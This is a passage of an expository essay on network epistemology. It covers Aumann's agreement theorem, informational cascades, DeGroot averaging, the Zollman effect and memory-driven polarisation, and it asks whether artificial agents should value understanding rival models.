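# Isolation and shared error in networks of bounded agents, and whether artificial agents should value understanding rival models

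## The two claims and the ideal case they depart from

Network epistemology studies how beliefs form and spread among agents who learn partly from one another. The agents may be people, research teams, firms or computer programs. Much of the field concerns how groups fail, whether by settling on a falsehood, splitting into camps that never reconcile, or no longer sharing the information that would have corrected them. Psychological biases such as wishful thinking and conformity are possible causes. But Zollman, in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field's models and experiments, points out that groups of fully rational individuals can also produce fads and groupthink, so these failures don't require individual biases.

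Two claims start from that observation. The generality claim is that isolation and group-level error can arise in any network of bounded agents and are not peculiar to human psychology. The design claim is that, if the generality claim holds, artificial agents that work in groups face the same danger, so their builders would need to make them value understanding other agents' rival models of the world. The design claim rests on the premise that such understanding is instrumentally rational, meaning that it helps an agent get whatever else it wants.

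The generality claim is only that errors can occur, and a network in which they can occur may still get most questions right. The design claim needs much more support, because an agent that benefits from understanding its rivals might seek that understanding without being designed to value it.

### Error, camps and isolation

A bounded agent is one whose memory, attention, computation or set of hypotheses is too small for exact Bayesian reasoning about everything it observes. A Bayesian reasoner assigns a prior probability to every possibility and uses Bayes' rule to update these to posterior probabilities as evidence comes in. No physical agent can do this for everything it observes, so people and machines are all bounded agents. A network is a set of agents and the links that determine who observes or hears whom.

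A shared error is a false belief that most or all of a group settles on even though the group's combined evidence points the other way. If every doctor in a hospital has seen misleading trial results and they all conclude that a useless drug works, they have had bad luck, and a better exchange of views would not have helped. But if their combined results count against the drug and they still endorse it, something went wrong in how the evidence spread among them.

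Polarisation is the lasting division of a group into camps with opposed beliefs about the same question, though Zollman warns that researchers use the word for many different concepts. An agent or camp is epistemically isolated when it no longer learns from others. This can happen because it does not hear them, does not trust them, or cannot interpret what they tell it.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes not hearing other voices from not trusting them, which public debate tends to conflate. An epistemic bubble excludes voices by omission. Nguyen imagines relying for news on a circle of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics, all absorbed in opera, ballet and contemporary art. Everything they pass on may be true, but a person who depends on them could still miss the country's slide into fascism. The problem is the circle's narrow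 coverage rather than a defect in any member. Bubbles also inflate confidence. Someone who picks trusted peers because those peers already favour a certain diet, then takes their agreement as confirmation, has learned nothing from it, because the selection guaranteed the agreement.

Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community that creates a large disparity in trust between members and non-members, and in which membership requires agreement with a core set of beliefs that support that disparity. Members may hear outside voices, but they have learned in advance to discount them. Exposure to missing evidence can break an epistemic bubble, but it may reinforce an echo chamber, because an outsider's objection fits what insiders have taught members about outsiders. Members don't have to be careless or stupid. A child whose parents belong to an echo chamber has good reason to trust them, and can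 conscientiously weigh new testimony against what they taught and still reject all of it.

In a network, a bubble depends on which links exist, while an echo chamber depends on how much weight agents give to the information they receive through those links. Bouwknegt draws this parallel in *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* and warns that most empirical studies of "echo chambers" measure exposure, so they are studies of bubbles. One of Bouwknegt's examples is a study of vaccine discussions on Twitter, which reported that users at the two extremes rarely interact. That finding does not show how either side would treat the other's evidence if they encountered it.

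Neither of Nguyen's terms covers an agent that hears a message and trusts its sender but cannot work out what the message implies. The design claim bears most directly on this third way of becoming isolated.

### Understanding a rival is not agreeing with it

An agent understands a rival model if it can predict what the model's holder would conclude from given evidence, and it agrees with the holder if they hold the same belief. A physician may know exactly which remedy a homeopath will pick for each symptom and believe that none of the remedies works. Agents can also agree without understanding each other. Two agents who assign a claim probabilities of 10% and 90% can split the difference and agree on 50% without either knowing why the other started where it did.

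The design claim is only about understanding, so evidence that agents converge or keep disagreeing does not by itself support or undermine it. Still, understanding and agreement are connected. In the classical theory, rational agents come to agree entirely through understanding each other.

### Why ideal agents cannot agree to disagree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal, even if they are based on quite different information.

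A fact is common knowledge only if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this demanding condition with a class whose instructor will be late. If each student knows this but thinks nobody else does, the fact is only mutual knowledge. It becomes common knowledge once a student announces it aloud.

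The proof is short. Divide the possible states of the world into cells, so that each agent learns which of its own cells contains the true state and nothing more. Now take the smallest set of states that contains the true one and that no cell of either agent straddles. Call it *P*. An event is common knowledge exactly when it holds throughout *P*. Suppose it is common knowledge that agent 1 gives event *A* the probability *q*₁. Then agent 1 would give *A* that same probability in every one of its cells inside *P*. So *A* takes up a fraction *q*₁ of the prior probability of each cell, and therefore of *P* as a whole:

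p(A ∩ P) = q₁ · p(P)

The same reasoning for agent 2 gives p(A ∩ P) = q₂ · p(P). Both agents use the same prior *p* and the same set *P*, so *q*₁ = *q*₂. Aumann called the result "mathematically trivial" once the framework was in place.

Mutual knowledge of each other's probabilities does not guarantee that two agents agree, as an example with four equally likely states shows. Agent 1 can tell {1,2} from {3,4}, and agent 2 can tell {1,2,3} from {4}. The event is {1,4} and the true state is 2. Agent 1 assigns the event probability 1/2, agent 2 assigns it 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. They can still disagree because agent 2 cannot rule out state 3, where agent 1 would not know whether agent 2's probability was 1/3 or 1.

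Aumann noted that people who respect one another still disagree strongly, which might count against the assumption that they share a prior. He thought the evidence was inconclusive because people may also suspect each other of systematic bias, in which case a colleague's stated probability doesn't carry the same information as an ideal reasoner's.

### How two agents talk their way to agreement

The theorem describes a state in which the posteriors are already common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how two agents can reach that state. If they have a common prior and finitely many cells, they will converge on one probability by taking turns announcing their probabilities and revising after each announcement. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022), this takes fewer steps than the two agents' combined number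 of cells.

Liang works through an example that shows the mechanism. Nine states are equally likely, the true state is 1, and two agents estimate the probability of the event {3,4}. Agent 1 can tell only which of the sets {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state. Agent 2 can tell only which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. Liang has the agents speak simultaneously, but the logic is easier to follow if they take turns.

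| Announcement | What it rules out, and why | States still open to both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where agent 1 would have announced 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Agent 2: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where agent 2 would have announced 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Agent 1: 1/3 | 4, where agent 1 would have announced 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Agent 2: 1/3 | nothing further | 1 to 3 |

In the third line, agent 1 repeats its earlier number, which gives agent 2 new information. If the true state had been 4, agent 1 would have started from {4,5,6}, learned from agent 2's announcement that only states 1 to 4 remained, and become certain that the event had happened. Because agent 1 did not change its number, agent 2 can rule out state 4 and drops from 1/2 to 1/3. The two would also have reached 1/3 by pooling their information. That is the best estimate their joint evidence supports, even though the event has not happened in state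 1, the true state.

Each agent in this exchange treats the other's stated belief as evidence about what the other must have observed, rather than compromising. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, a LessWrong post on the 1982 paper, contrasts this process with haggling in a market. Agent 2 can make this inference only because it knows how agent 1 sorts the states and what agent 1 would have announced in each. This knowledge is understanding in the sense defined above, and the agents' agreement is a by-product of it.

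A coin example from Aumann's paper shows why it matters whether each person knows how much evidence the other has. Two people begin with every bias of a coin equally likely, and each sees one private toss, one heads and one tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. They exchange these numbers, each infers the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. If instead each sees four tosses, with three heads and a tail for one and a head and three tails for the other, the probabilities are again 2/3 and 1/3. But if neither knows how many tosses the other saw, neither knows how much evidence the other's number is based on, and one exchange may not bring them to agreement. By Aumann's result, further rounds would do so, provided that both can make the increasingly elaborate inferences required.

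Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number *n*, two agents in such a conversation can repeat the same conflicting probabilities for *n* − 1 steps and then agree at the next. *Rational Dialogues* (2023) gives an example in which two agents with a common prior both announce 1/4, repeat it for four announcements in all, and then both move to 3/4. An observer who stopped listening before the move would have mistaken 1/4 for a stable consensus.

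Agreement can also leave evidence permanently unused. In the LessWrong post's example, Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private, and both roll a six. Each then states the probability that the rolls match. Both say 1/6, as they would have after any roll, so their answers reveal nothing about what they rolled. They have common knowledge that they agree, and both think the rolls differ with probability 5/6, although their pooled evidence proves a match. This meets the definition of a shared error. Neither has reasoned badly, but they should have told each other their rolls instead of only their estimates.

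Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. With probability 1, the exchange leads in a single step to the belief that pooling would have produced, because exact symmetry is a coincidence. If the dice were slightly unfair, with chances from 16.4% to 17.0% for the different faces, each roll would yield a different probability of a match, so announcing the probability would reveal the roll. This depends on very precise messages, and agents who rounded to whole percentages would lose nearly all of the benefit.

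Small gaps in what the agents know about each other do less harm to agreement. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves a relaxed version of the dialogue result: if each agent approximately knows the other's posterior in the long run, their final posteriors are approximately equal.

### Different priors, same evidence

Everything so far depends on the common prior. Without it, as *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) notes, agents who exchange announcements may disagree forever, even if they understand each other perfectly.

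In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins studied agents who have different priors and watch the same endless stream of data. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, their theorem requires that neither agent assign probability zero to anything about the stream that the other thinks possible. The agents can otherwise differ by any amount about how probable things are. If the condition holds, each agent is certain that their forecasts of the entire future will merge, so that they eventually assign nearly the same probability to every future event.

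QuantEcon simulates a sceptic, who begins by giving a coin an 11% chance of heads, and an optimist, who begins at 89%. Both watch 600 flips of a coin that in fact lands heads 65% of the time. By the end their forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point. Their full distributions over the coin's bias are slower to meet. The distance between them, on a scale where 1 means no overlap, falls from 0.99 to 0.23, and halving it again would take roughly four times as many flips. (Strictly, a different theorem, Bernstein–von Mises, explains merging for a coin with one fixed bias. Blackwell and Dubins's covers streams of the kind that the agents themselves expect.)

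Without the condition on zero probabilities, agents may never come to agree. If one agent is certain that the bias is 50% and the other that it is 70%, no number of flips will change either one's mind, and the distance stays at 1 forever. Both calculate correctly, but each has left out the other's hypothesis. Any agent that considers too few hypotheses has the same problem.

### What the ideal case takes for granted

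Between them, these results rest on four assumptions.

- The agents share a prior, or at least have priors that rule out none of the same possibilities and an unlimited supply of common data. Aumann's proof needs more than bare sameness. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, lists four assumptions that the proof uses and the theorem's usual statement omits. One is that the agents commonly know, of some particular prior, that it is the one they share. Another is that they commonly know that each of them updates on it by conditionalization, that is, by Bayes' rule.
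- They agree on what the evidence means. In the nine-state example each agent knows exactly how the other's observations depend on the state of the world. Watching the same data does not secure this. Two doctors could come to agree on how many future tests will return positive and still disagree on whether a positive result indicates the disease.
- Messages carry full probabilities, and they reach a listener who believes them. An agent who sees only which option another chose cannot tell 51% confidence from 99%. Epistemic bubbles arise when messages do not arrive, and echo chambers when listeners do not believe them.
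- Memory and computation are unlimited. Each agent must work out what the other would have announced in every possible state, after every announcement so far. In a larger network, Zollman observes, a full Bayesian would need probabilities for all the information that anyone might hold and for everything that anyone might declare, and also for the shape of the network if that is unknown.

Apart from the case of fair dice, the failures that network epistemologists study come from dropping one or more of these four assumptions, and only the last concerns reasoning power. Two agents with unlimited computing power can still disagree forever if their priors differ. Perfect reasoners who choose one after another, seeing one another's choices but not one another's probabilities, can all end up choosing wrongly.

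Some limits on reasoning do not prevent agreement. Geanakoplos (1989) identified which errors in processing information still leave agents unable to agree to disagree. For example, an agent that learns from a barking dog but infers nothing from a silent one is making a mistake, but it never rules out the truth, and Aumann's conclusion still holds. The generality claim is too modest in one respect, because a group can fail even when its agents are not bounded. Giving artificial agents more computing power, and changing nothing else, would address only one of the four assumptions.

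## How a group settles on one wrong answer

Capable agents can agree on something false for different reasons, and fixing one kind of failure can cause another. They may copy one another's choices instead of using their own evidence. They may exchange opinions freely but count the same evidence several times. Or they may share everything they find, get a run of unlucky results, and stop testing the better option.

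### Copying choices without seeing the evidence

In a cascade, each agent reasonably copies earlier choices and ignores its own evidence. Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* introduced the idea to economics in 1992, as did *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

Suppose one of two restaurants, A and B, is better, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Diners arrive one at a time. Each has a private tip that is right 70% of the time, independently of the other tips. Each sees which restaurant the earlier diners chose but not their tips. A diner picks whichever restaurant is more likely to be better, and tosses a coin if the odds are even.

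The first diner follows her tip, and the second can infer it from her choice. If his own tip agrees, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the two tips cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Now suppose that both have chosen A, and the third diner has a tip for B. The first choice is as good as a tip for A. The second is weaker evidence, because a coin toss may have produced it. If A is better, a second diner who has watched the first choose A will choose A too with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.85. If B is better, the probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × ½ = 0.65. Adding her own tip for B, the third diner arrives at these odds for A against B:

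(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.85 / 0.65) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 1.31

That makes A the better restaurant with a probability of 57%, so she goes to A against her own tip. She would also have gone there with a tip for A, which means that her choice gives the fourth diner no information. The fourth diner faces exactly the problem that she faced, as does everyone after. (If the first two choices differ, the second diner must have had a conflicting tip. The two tips then cancel, and the third diner starts afresh.)

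For each opening pair of diners, the probability that both choose correctly is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, and the probability that both choose wrongly is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. Otherwise they split and the process restarts. The chance that the cascade is wrong is 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. A diner using only her own tip would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching an endless queue improves her accuracy by only about five percentage points. If 25 diners pooled their tips and followed the majority, they would be wrong only 1.7% of the time. In a group of that size, more than nine in ten wrong cascades are therefore shared errors.

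The group does so badly because it uses so little of what its members know. On average, a cascade begins after two or three diners have chosen, and later tips don't affect anyone's choice. Anyone who sees the first two diners choose A should give A a 75% chance of being better, even after a hundred more have followed. A diner who reasons well knows there is a one-in-four chance that everyone is wrong, but still does best by choosing A.

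A diner who ignored the queue and acted on her tip would help everyone behind her but would, on average, get a worse meal herself. Zollman compares this to a public goods problem, in which behaviour that is best for each individual harms the group.

The same arithmetic shows that a cascade is fragile. If one diner publicly reveals a tip for B, the probability of A drops from 75% to 57% for everyone who hears it, and the next diner with a tip for B will follow that tip. If diners had announced their probabilities from the start, each announcement would have revealed that diner's tip, and no cascade would have formed.

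Cascades also depend on a limit to how strong private evidence can be. In the restaurant example, no tip is right more than 70% of the time, so none can outweigh two matching choices. Zollman cites a 2000 result by Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen that the group eventually converges on the correct answer if there is some chance of a private signal strong enough to overwhelm any amount of contrary social information. Convergence may take a long time if such signals are rare.

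Experimenters have run this game in the laboratory and paid subjects for correct answers. In the studies that Zollman surveys, groups waste information much as the theory predicts, although very long cascades may not follow it. Some subjects depart from the theory by sticking to their own signal, which helps the people behind them. Others make the cascade worse by treating late choices as further evidence, when those choices carry no information. When Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues gave some subjects a signal strong enough to justify breaking a cascade, those subjects did not always break it.

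People can also copy too little. In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026) had participants repeatedly guess an unknown state, using a private signal and their neighbours' past guesses. The participants underreacted to new information and imitated better-informed neighbours less than they should have. Some of the networks could not have combined the information even if everyone had behaved optimally.

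### Averaging opinions and counting them twice

Sharing full opinions prevents cascades, but only if listeners can work out what evidence lies behind each opinion. That soon becomes very hard when everyone keeps talking to everyone else. A bounded agent may settle for naive averaging, in which it forms each new opinion as a fixed weighted average of the opinions it hears. Several authors invented this rule independently. It usually carries the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. If *x*ⱼ(*t*) is agent *j*'s opinion in round *t*, and *T*ᵢⱼ is the weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j*, then

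*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*)

The weights each agent assigns, including the weight on its own opinion, add up to 1. The weights from all the agents form the trust matrix *T*.

If every agent's opinion can reach every other agent, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one agent gives its own opinion some weight, everyone ends up with the same opinion. (Without any self-weight, opinions may never settle. If one agent listens only to two others and they listen only to it, the two sides can swap opinions forever.) The final opinion is a weighted average of the starting ones:

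*x*\* = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ *x*ᵢ(0), where *sT* = *s* and Σᵢ *s*ᵢ = 1

The vector *s* measures each agent's influence. Mathematicians call it the stationary vector of *T* because multiplying it by *T* leaves it unchanged (*sT* = *s*). One round of averaging turns the opinions *x* into *Tx*, and *s*(*Tx*) = (*sT*)*x* = *sx*, so the average weighted by *s* is the same after every round. When all the opinions have become equal, they must equal that average, which is why *s* fixes the outcome. Because *sT* = *s*, an agent has a lot of influence if influential agents give it a lot of weight.

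Three colleagues estimate what fraction of patients a drug helps. One of them, the hub, gives her own opinion a weight of 0.5 and each of the others 0.25. The other two each give 0.5 to themselves, 0.5 to the hub and none to each other. Solving *sT* = *s* gives the hub an influence of ½ and each of the others ¼. If the hub starts with an estimate of 0.9 and the others with 0.3, they settle on 0.45 + 0.075 + 0.075 = 0.6.

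The mean of their estimates is only 0.5, and if the three are independent and equally reliable, the mean is the best way to combine them. Settling on a different value can reverse the group's conclusion. If the estimates start at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the group settles on 0.55 and decides that the drug helps most patients, although the mean is 0.43, which is below half.

Repeated rounds of averaging add to the problem. After one round, each of the hub's colleagues holds an opinion of 0.6, an equal blend of his own 0.3 and the hub's 0.9. In the next round, the hub averages in these opinions as if they were new, although half of each is her own earlier opinion. The numbers don't change further in this example, but anyone who treats agreement as confirmation will grow more confident from hearing an opinion repeated. An ideal reasoner would subtract her own contribution, but a naive averager cannot,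 because she receives only a number and can't tell how much of it came from her.

Large groups can still settle on a wrong answer, even though independent errors tend to cancel. Benjamin Golub and Matthew O. Jackson studied ever larger networks of naive averagers who each start with an independent, noisy estimate of the truth. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), they showed that the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks towards zero as the network grows.

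The three colleagues fail this test no matter how many others join them. If the hub splits the same 0.5 among a thousand others, and each of them still gives her 0.5, she has half of all the influence by the same equation. The consensus then has a typical error at least half as large as hers. In a ring where everyone gives equal weight to themselves and their two neighbours, each of *n* agents has an influence of 1/*n*, and the errors cancel.

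Counting an agent's listeners is not enough to check Golub and Jackson's condition, because the condition is about influence. An agent with a single listener can sway the whole group if that listener is the hub. Even when the condition holds, the group keeps any bias that its starting estimates share, because averaging cannot remove an error that everybody makes.

Unequal influence can help, however, when some agents are more reliable than others. Zollman notes that the most accurate networks then give the more reliable agents more connections. The hub's double weight would be exactly right if the variance of her errors were half that of each colleague's. Naive averaging goes wrong when agents' influence depends on their position in the network and that position is unrelated to their reliability.

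People's behaviour partly fits the DeGroot rule. Zollman describes two experiments, published in 2015 and 2017, in which group estimates leaned towards the initial guesses of the better-connected members, as the rule predicts. In another, from 2012, subjects failed to discount repeated information, but the rule could not account for the groups' final opinions. In a fourth, a group with mostly local links outperformed one in which everyone heard everyone, which contradicts the rule because the fully connected network should be among the best for averaging.

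When a question has only two answers, many subjects adopt the majority view among their neighbours, especially if they know little about the rest of the network. But in one study of three-person networks, subjects behaved largely as Bayesians. People may be able to do the full Bayesian calculation only when they have few sources to track.

### Abandoning the better option too early

Diners in a queue and colleagues comparing estimates have all their evidence before they start. Doctors choosing between two drugs produce new evidence when they prescribe one, so if they all give up on a drug, they also stop learning about it. Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal built a model of such groups in *Learning from Neighbours* (1998), and most later work on the question uses a version of it.

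In the version that Zollman brought into philosophy, agents choose repeatedly between an old option that they know succeeds half the time and a new one that succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. They don't know which. Each agent has a credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how probable it thinks it is that the new option is better. In every round, agents with a credence above 0.5 try the new option a set number of times, and the rest use the old one. They then see their own results and their neighbours', and update by Bayes' rule. Michalski, Serwata and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Network Epistemology*, write out the update, which is simplest in terms of odds. After *k* successes in *n* trials of the new option,

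new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(2*k* − *n*)

Each success multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, and each failure divides them by that factor. The old option's results don't change the odds, because everyone already knows its success rate.

For example, three doctors might all begin with a credence of 0.8 that a new drug cures 60% of patients rather than 40%, the only other rate they consider possible. The drug does cure 60%. Each doctor tries it on ten patients, and by chance fewer of the first doctor's patients recover than expected.

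| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures among ten patients | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| New credence if all three share results | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| New credence if 1 and 3 share only with 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

With full sharing, each doctor sees 13 cures in 30. The odds that the new drug is better fall from 4 to 4 × 1.5⁻⁴ ≈ 0.79, and all three return to the old drug. Nobody tests the new one again, so nothing can correct the mistake. If doctors 1 and 3 talk only to doctor 2, doctor 3 sees 10 cures in 20, which is neutral, and keeps using the new drug. If six of doctor 3's next ten patients recover, doctor 2's credence rises to 0.64. Doctor 2 then uses the new drug again, and doctor 1 sees the results.

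The opposite error tends to correct itself, because doctors who wrongly favour a bad new drug keep using it and see it fail repeatedly.

Unlike agents in a cascade, the fully connected doctors have used all their evidence correctly. That evidence does count against the drug, so they have not made a shared error. They needed more evidence, but full communication led them all to stop gathering it at the same time.

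*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes Zollman's 2007 simulations of such groups, which had three to ten members. Zollman compared a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone's results, with sparser ones such as a cycle, in which each agent sees only two neighbours' results. More connections made the groups agree sooner but made them more likely to agree on the worse option.

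This pattern is now called the "Zollman effect". *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) found it again among agents that started with richer beliefs about the new option's success rate. On this account, a group is protected when its members keep trying different things for a while. Either sparse links or strong initial opinions can produce this temporary diversity, but a group with both may stay diverse indefinitely and never agree.

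### How narrow the effect is

The two options in Zollman's simulations had success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, a difference of one success in a thousand trials. He stated that changing this gap would alter the size of the effect but not the ranking of the networks. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this with at least 10,000 simulated groups at each setting. With ten agents and 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network was below two percentage points when the better option's success rate was 0.51, and zero at 0.525 and above. The advantage grew when agents collected fewer results per round, since small batches are misleading more often, and shrank as groups got larger. It never reversed, but it was undetectable over most of the range they examined.

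A short calculation shows why larger groups fail less often. If an option is better, the probability that the evidence will ever multiply the odds against it by a factor of *f* is at most 1/*f*. In a complete network everyone sees the same evidence, so the agent who started out most confident in the better option is the last to abandon it. If that agent began at odds of 9 to 1 in its favor, the group will abandon the better option with a probability of at most 1/9. When the starting credences of *N* agents are random numbers between 0 and 1, averaging over the most confident agent's starting point limits the probability of failure to at most 1/(*N* − 1). That is 11% for ten agents and 1% for a hundred. Rosenstock and colleagues' complete networks of 100 agents failed in 0.88% of runs, just under this limit.

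Cycle networks of 100 agents never failed, but took 1,977 rounds on average to reach agreement, compared with 20 for the complete network. At that size, cutting links would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point and make agreement take about a hundred times as long.

Large groups fail less often mainly because they almost always include someone who is very hard to discourage. Without such members, even a large group can fail often. In *Group problem solving*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) simulated agents who chose between two options with success rates of 0.50 and 0.49. The agents didn't know either rate, made one trial per period, and started with opinions that carried no more weight than a handful of trials. In a group of 48 with about 78% of all possible links, everyone settled on the worse option in about a quarter of runs.

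When the group had just enough links to connect everyone, average accuracy after 2,000 periods was about the same, close to 80%, but the failures were different. In a typical run of this sparse group, about four-fifths of the agents had found the better option and the rest had not yet heard about it. Someone who cares about the worst case would therefore prefer the sparse group.

Those stragglers show that sparse networks also have a drawback, because discoveries spread through them slowly. Jonard and colleagues found that less communication was always better only in groups of up to eight members. In groups of twelve or more, accuracy peaked at an intermediate density, with about 35% of possible links in place. When they let the simulation run for 10,000 periods, the peak moved to around 20%, because the sparser groups had more time to spread what they had found. They also divided 96 agents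 into tight clusters and redirected some links at random across the whole network. Clusters of 12 to 24 did best with about a tenth of the links redirected, which was enough for one cluster's discovery to correct another's mistake.

The evidence from human groups is mixed. Experimenters usually give them a different task, a search through many possible solutions in which good ones may lie far apart. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), which summarises that work, reports that dense networks do best when small improvements lead steadily to the best solution, while sparser ones do better when there are many dead ends. Dense networks also work better when their members copy the majority than when they all copy whoever is currently ahead.

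In *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16. Networks that spread information quickly outperformed slow ones, even on a complex problem, which is the reverse of what the earlier studies would suggest. Zollman's survey lists this work among experiments in which limiting information sometimes helped, but Mason and Watts's main result was the opposite.

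### Keeping the alternatives alive

Cutting links between agents is an odd remedy for the Zollman effect, which appears when good data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that this is when agents most need to see one another's results. They prefer to keep communication open and change how agents respond to those results. Stubborn or exploratory agents keep testing an option that looks worse, and a higher standard of proof stops everyone from dropping it after one bad batch of data.

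An earlier model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman supports this. Its agents try the apparently worse option in a fixed share of rounds. When they rarely explore, the cycle beats the complete network, and when they explore often, the complete network wins. (Rosenstock and colleagues found that both differences fade as the better option becomes easier to recognise.)

Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compare five ways a community can avoid premature convergence. Besides thinning out its links, it can add members, start with firmer opinions, use learning methods that adapt as results come in, or rely on weak ties. With any of these methods, greater accuracy often requires a lot of resources. If the options are drugs, for example, each trial of the worse one means a patient receives the worse treatment.

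Individuals have little reason to explore as much as the group needs, since each bears the losses from their own experiments while everyone shares the findings. Agents who make several decisions in a row have some selfish reason to experiment, because they can use what they learn before their turn ends. In *Bandit Social Learning With Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) found that this is typically not enough, and that the group's expected loss, compared with always choosing the best option, keeps growing in proportion to time.

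A group can avoid settling on the wrong option if its agents' goals happen to reward variety. Banihashem and colleagues describe agents who choose twice between two options, each of which pays a fixed but unknown amount, and who care only about the larger of their two payoffs. Such an agent loses nothing by trying both options, and everyone who comes later learns which one is better.

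## How a group splits into lasting camps

Keeping several options open helps a group only if its members eventually learn from one another's results. In the models of copying, averaging and experimenting, connected groups tend to settle on one answer, right or wrong. A group stays divided only if something stops its members from bringing one another into agreement. They may forget the other side's evidence, distrust it or interpret it differently.

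Psychologists often trace polarisation to motivated reasoning. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty both read two studies, one appearing to show that it deters crime and the other appearing to show the opposite. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, and the two sides ended up further apart. The agents in the models below have accuracy as their only goal, but they can still form camps.

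### Forgetting the other side's reasons

Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2018), in *Rational social and political polarization*, simulated a group that, like a jury, discusses one yes-or-no question by exchanging reasons. Each reason supports one answer with a fixed strength, and an agent believes the answer whose reasons have the greater total strength. The main simulations have 50 agents and 500 reasons, and each agent can remember only seven reasons at a time. At each step, a randomly chosen agent tells everyone one of her reasons. In a second version, every agent also receives a random reason from the outside world at each step.

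An agent who learns an eighth reason has to forget one. The group splits when agents work out which answer the eight reasons support on balance and forget the weakest reason against it, giving up a reason for it only when no opposing ones remain. The group does not split if agents forget a reason at random or simply forget the weakest.

| Memory | Agents only talk | Agents also receive new reasons |
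|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | All share the same reasons after 61,291 steps on average | 372 steps |
| Seven reasons, forget one at random | 3,633 steps | Opinions keep drifting, but no camps form |
| Seven reasons, forget the weakest | 794 steps | 140 steps |
| Seven reasons, forget the weakest that conflicts with one's view | Only 36 groups in 1,000 ever share the same reasons | None in 1,000 |

New evidence helps agents with unlimited memory agree faster, but it drives agents that forget conflicting reasons further apart. The agents in each camp gradually fill their seven memory places with the strongest reasons for their own side. When agents received new reasons, the smaller camp held at least a fifth of the group in over 92% of runs. Even when agents could remember 50 of 100 reasons, a split occurred in 68% of the groups that only talked and 82% of those that also received new reasons.

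This route to polarisation requires limited memory, since agents who never forget always come to agree. Limited memory is not enough by itself, because agents who forget their weakest reasons also come to agree, though possibly on the wrong answer. A rough calculation, with strengths distributed as in the simulations, suggests that the seven strongest reasons point against the balance of all 500 about a third of the time.

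Singer and colleagues argue that forgetting conflicting reasons is rational for an agent who must forget something. In their example, Ada can remember only four reasons. She has reasons of strength 6 and 7 for a claim and 6 and 8 against it, so she rejects it by a margin of 1. She then learns a new reason of strength 5 in favour, and all five together support the claim by a margin of 4. If she forgets the new reason because it is the weakest, she will reject the claim again. She now considers that answer mistaken and based on less evidence. If she instead forgets the opposing reason of strength 6, she will keep the answer supported by the five reasons together.

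They add that it is valuable for a person's reasons to cohere, and that anyone who rationally believes a claim must regard the evidence against it as misleading. Unlike the subjects in the death-penalty experiment, Ada weighs each new reason before she forgets anything, so a strong enough reason can change her mind.

This defence works better for Ada's answer than for her confidence. Her five reasons supported the claim by 4, but the four she keeps support it by 10, even though she has learned nothing new. Singer and colleagues discuss a starker case, raised by a reviewer, in which Cada has room for seven reasons and favours a claim by 14 to 13. She learns a trivial reason of strength 0.5 on her own side and has to drop an opposing reason of strength 6 to make room for it, which raises her margin from 1 to 7.5.

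In response, Singer and colleagues tested two milder rules. Under one, agents drop conflicting reasons only when they already hold a fairly strong belief. Under the other, they give double weight to reasons on their own side when deciding what to forget. Between 49% and 88% of groups still polarised, so the result does not depend on the extreme rule. But the milder rules have the same flaw, which is that agents treat the reasons they remember as if they were all the evidence.

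Ada could avoid this by remembering one more number, the overall margin of everything she has heard. She would also need to recognise reasons she had already counted, or repetition would inflate the total. Singer and colleagues show that their rule has an advantage over two others, but an agent with little memory could use other rules too.

### Trusting those who already agree

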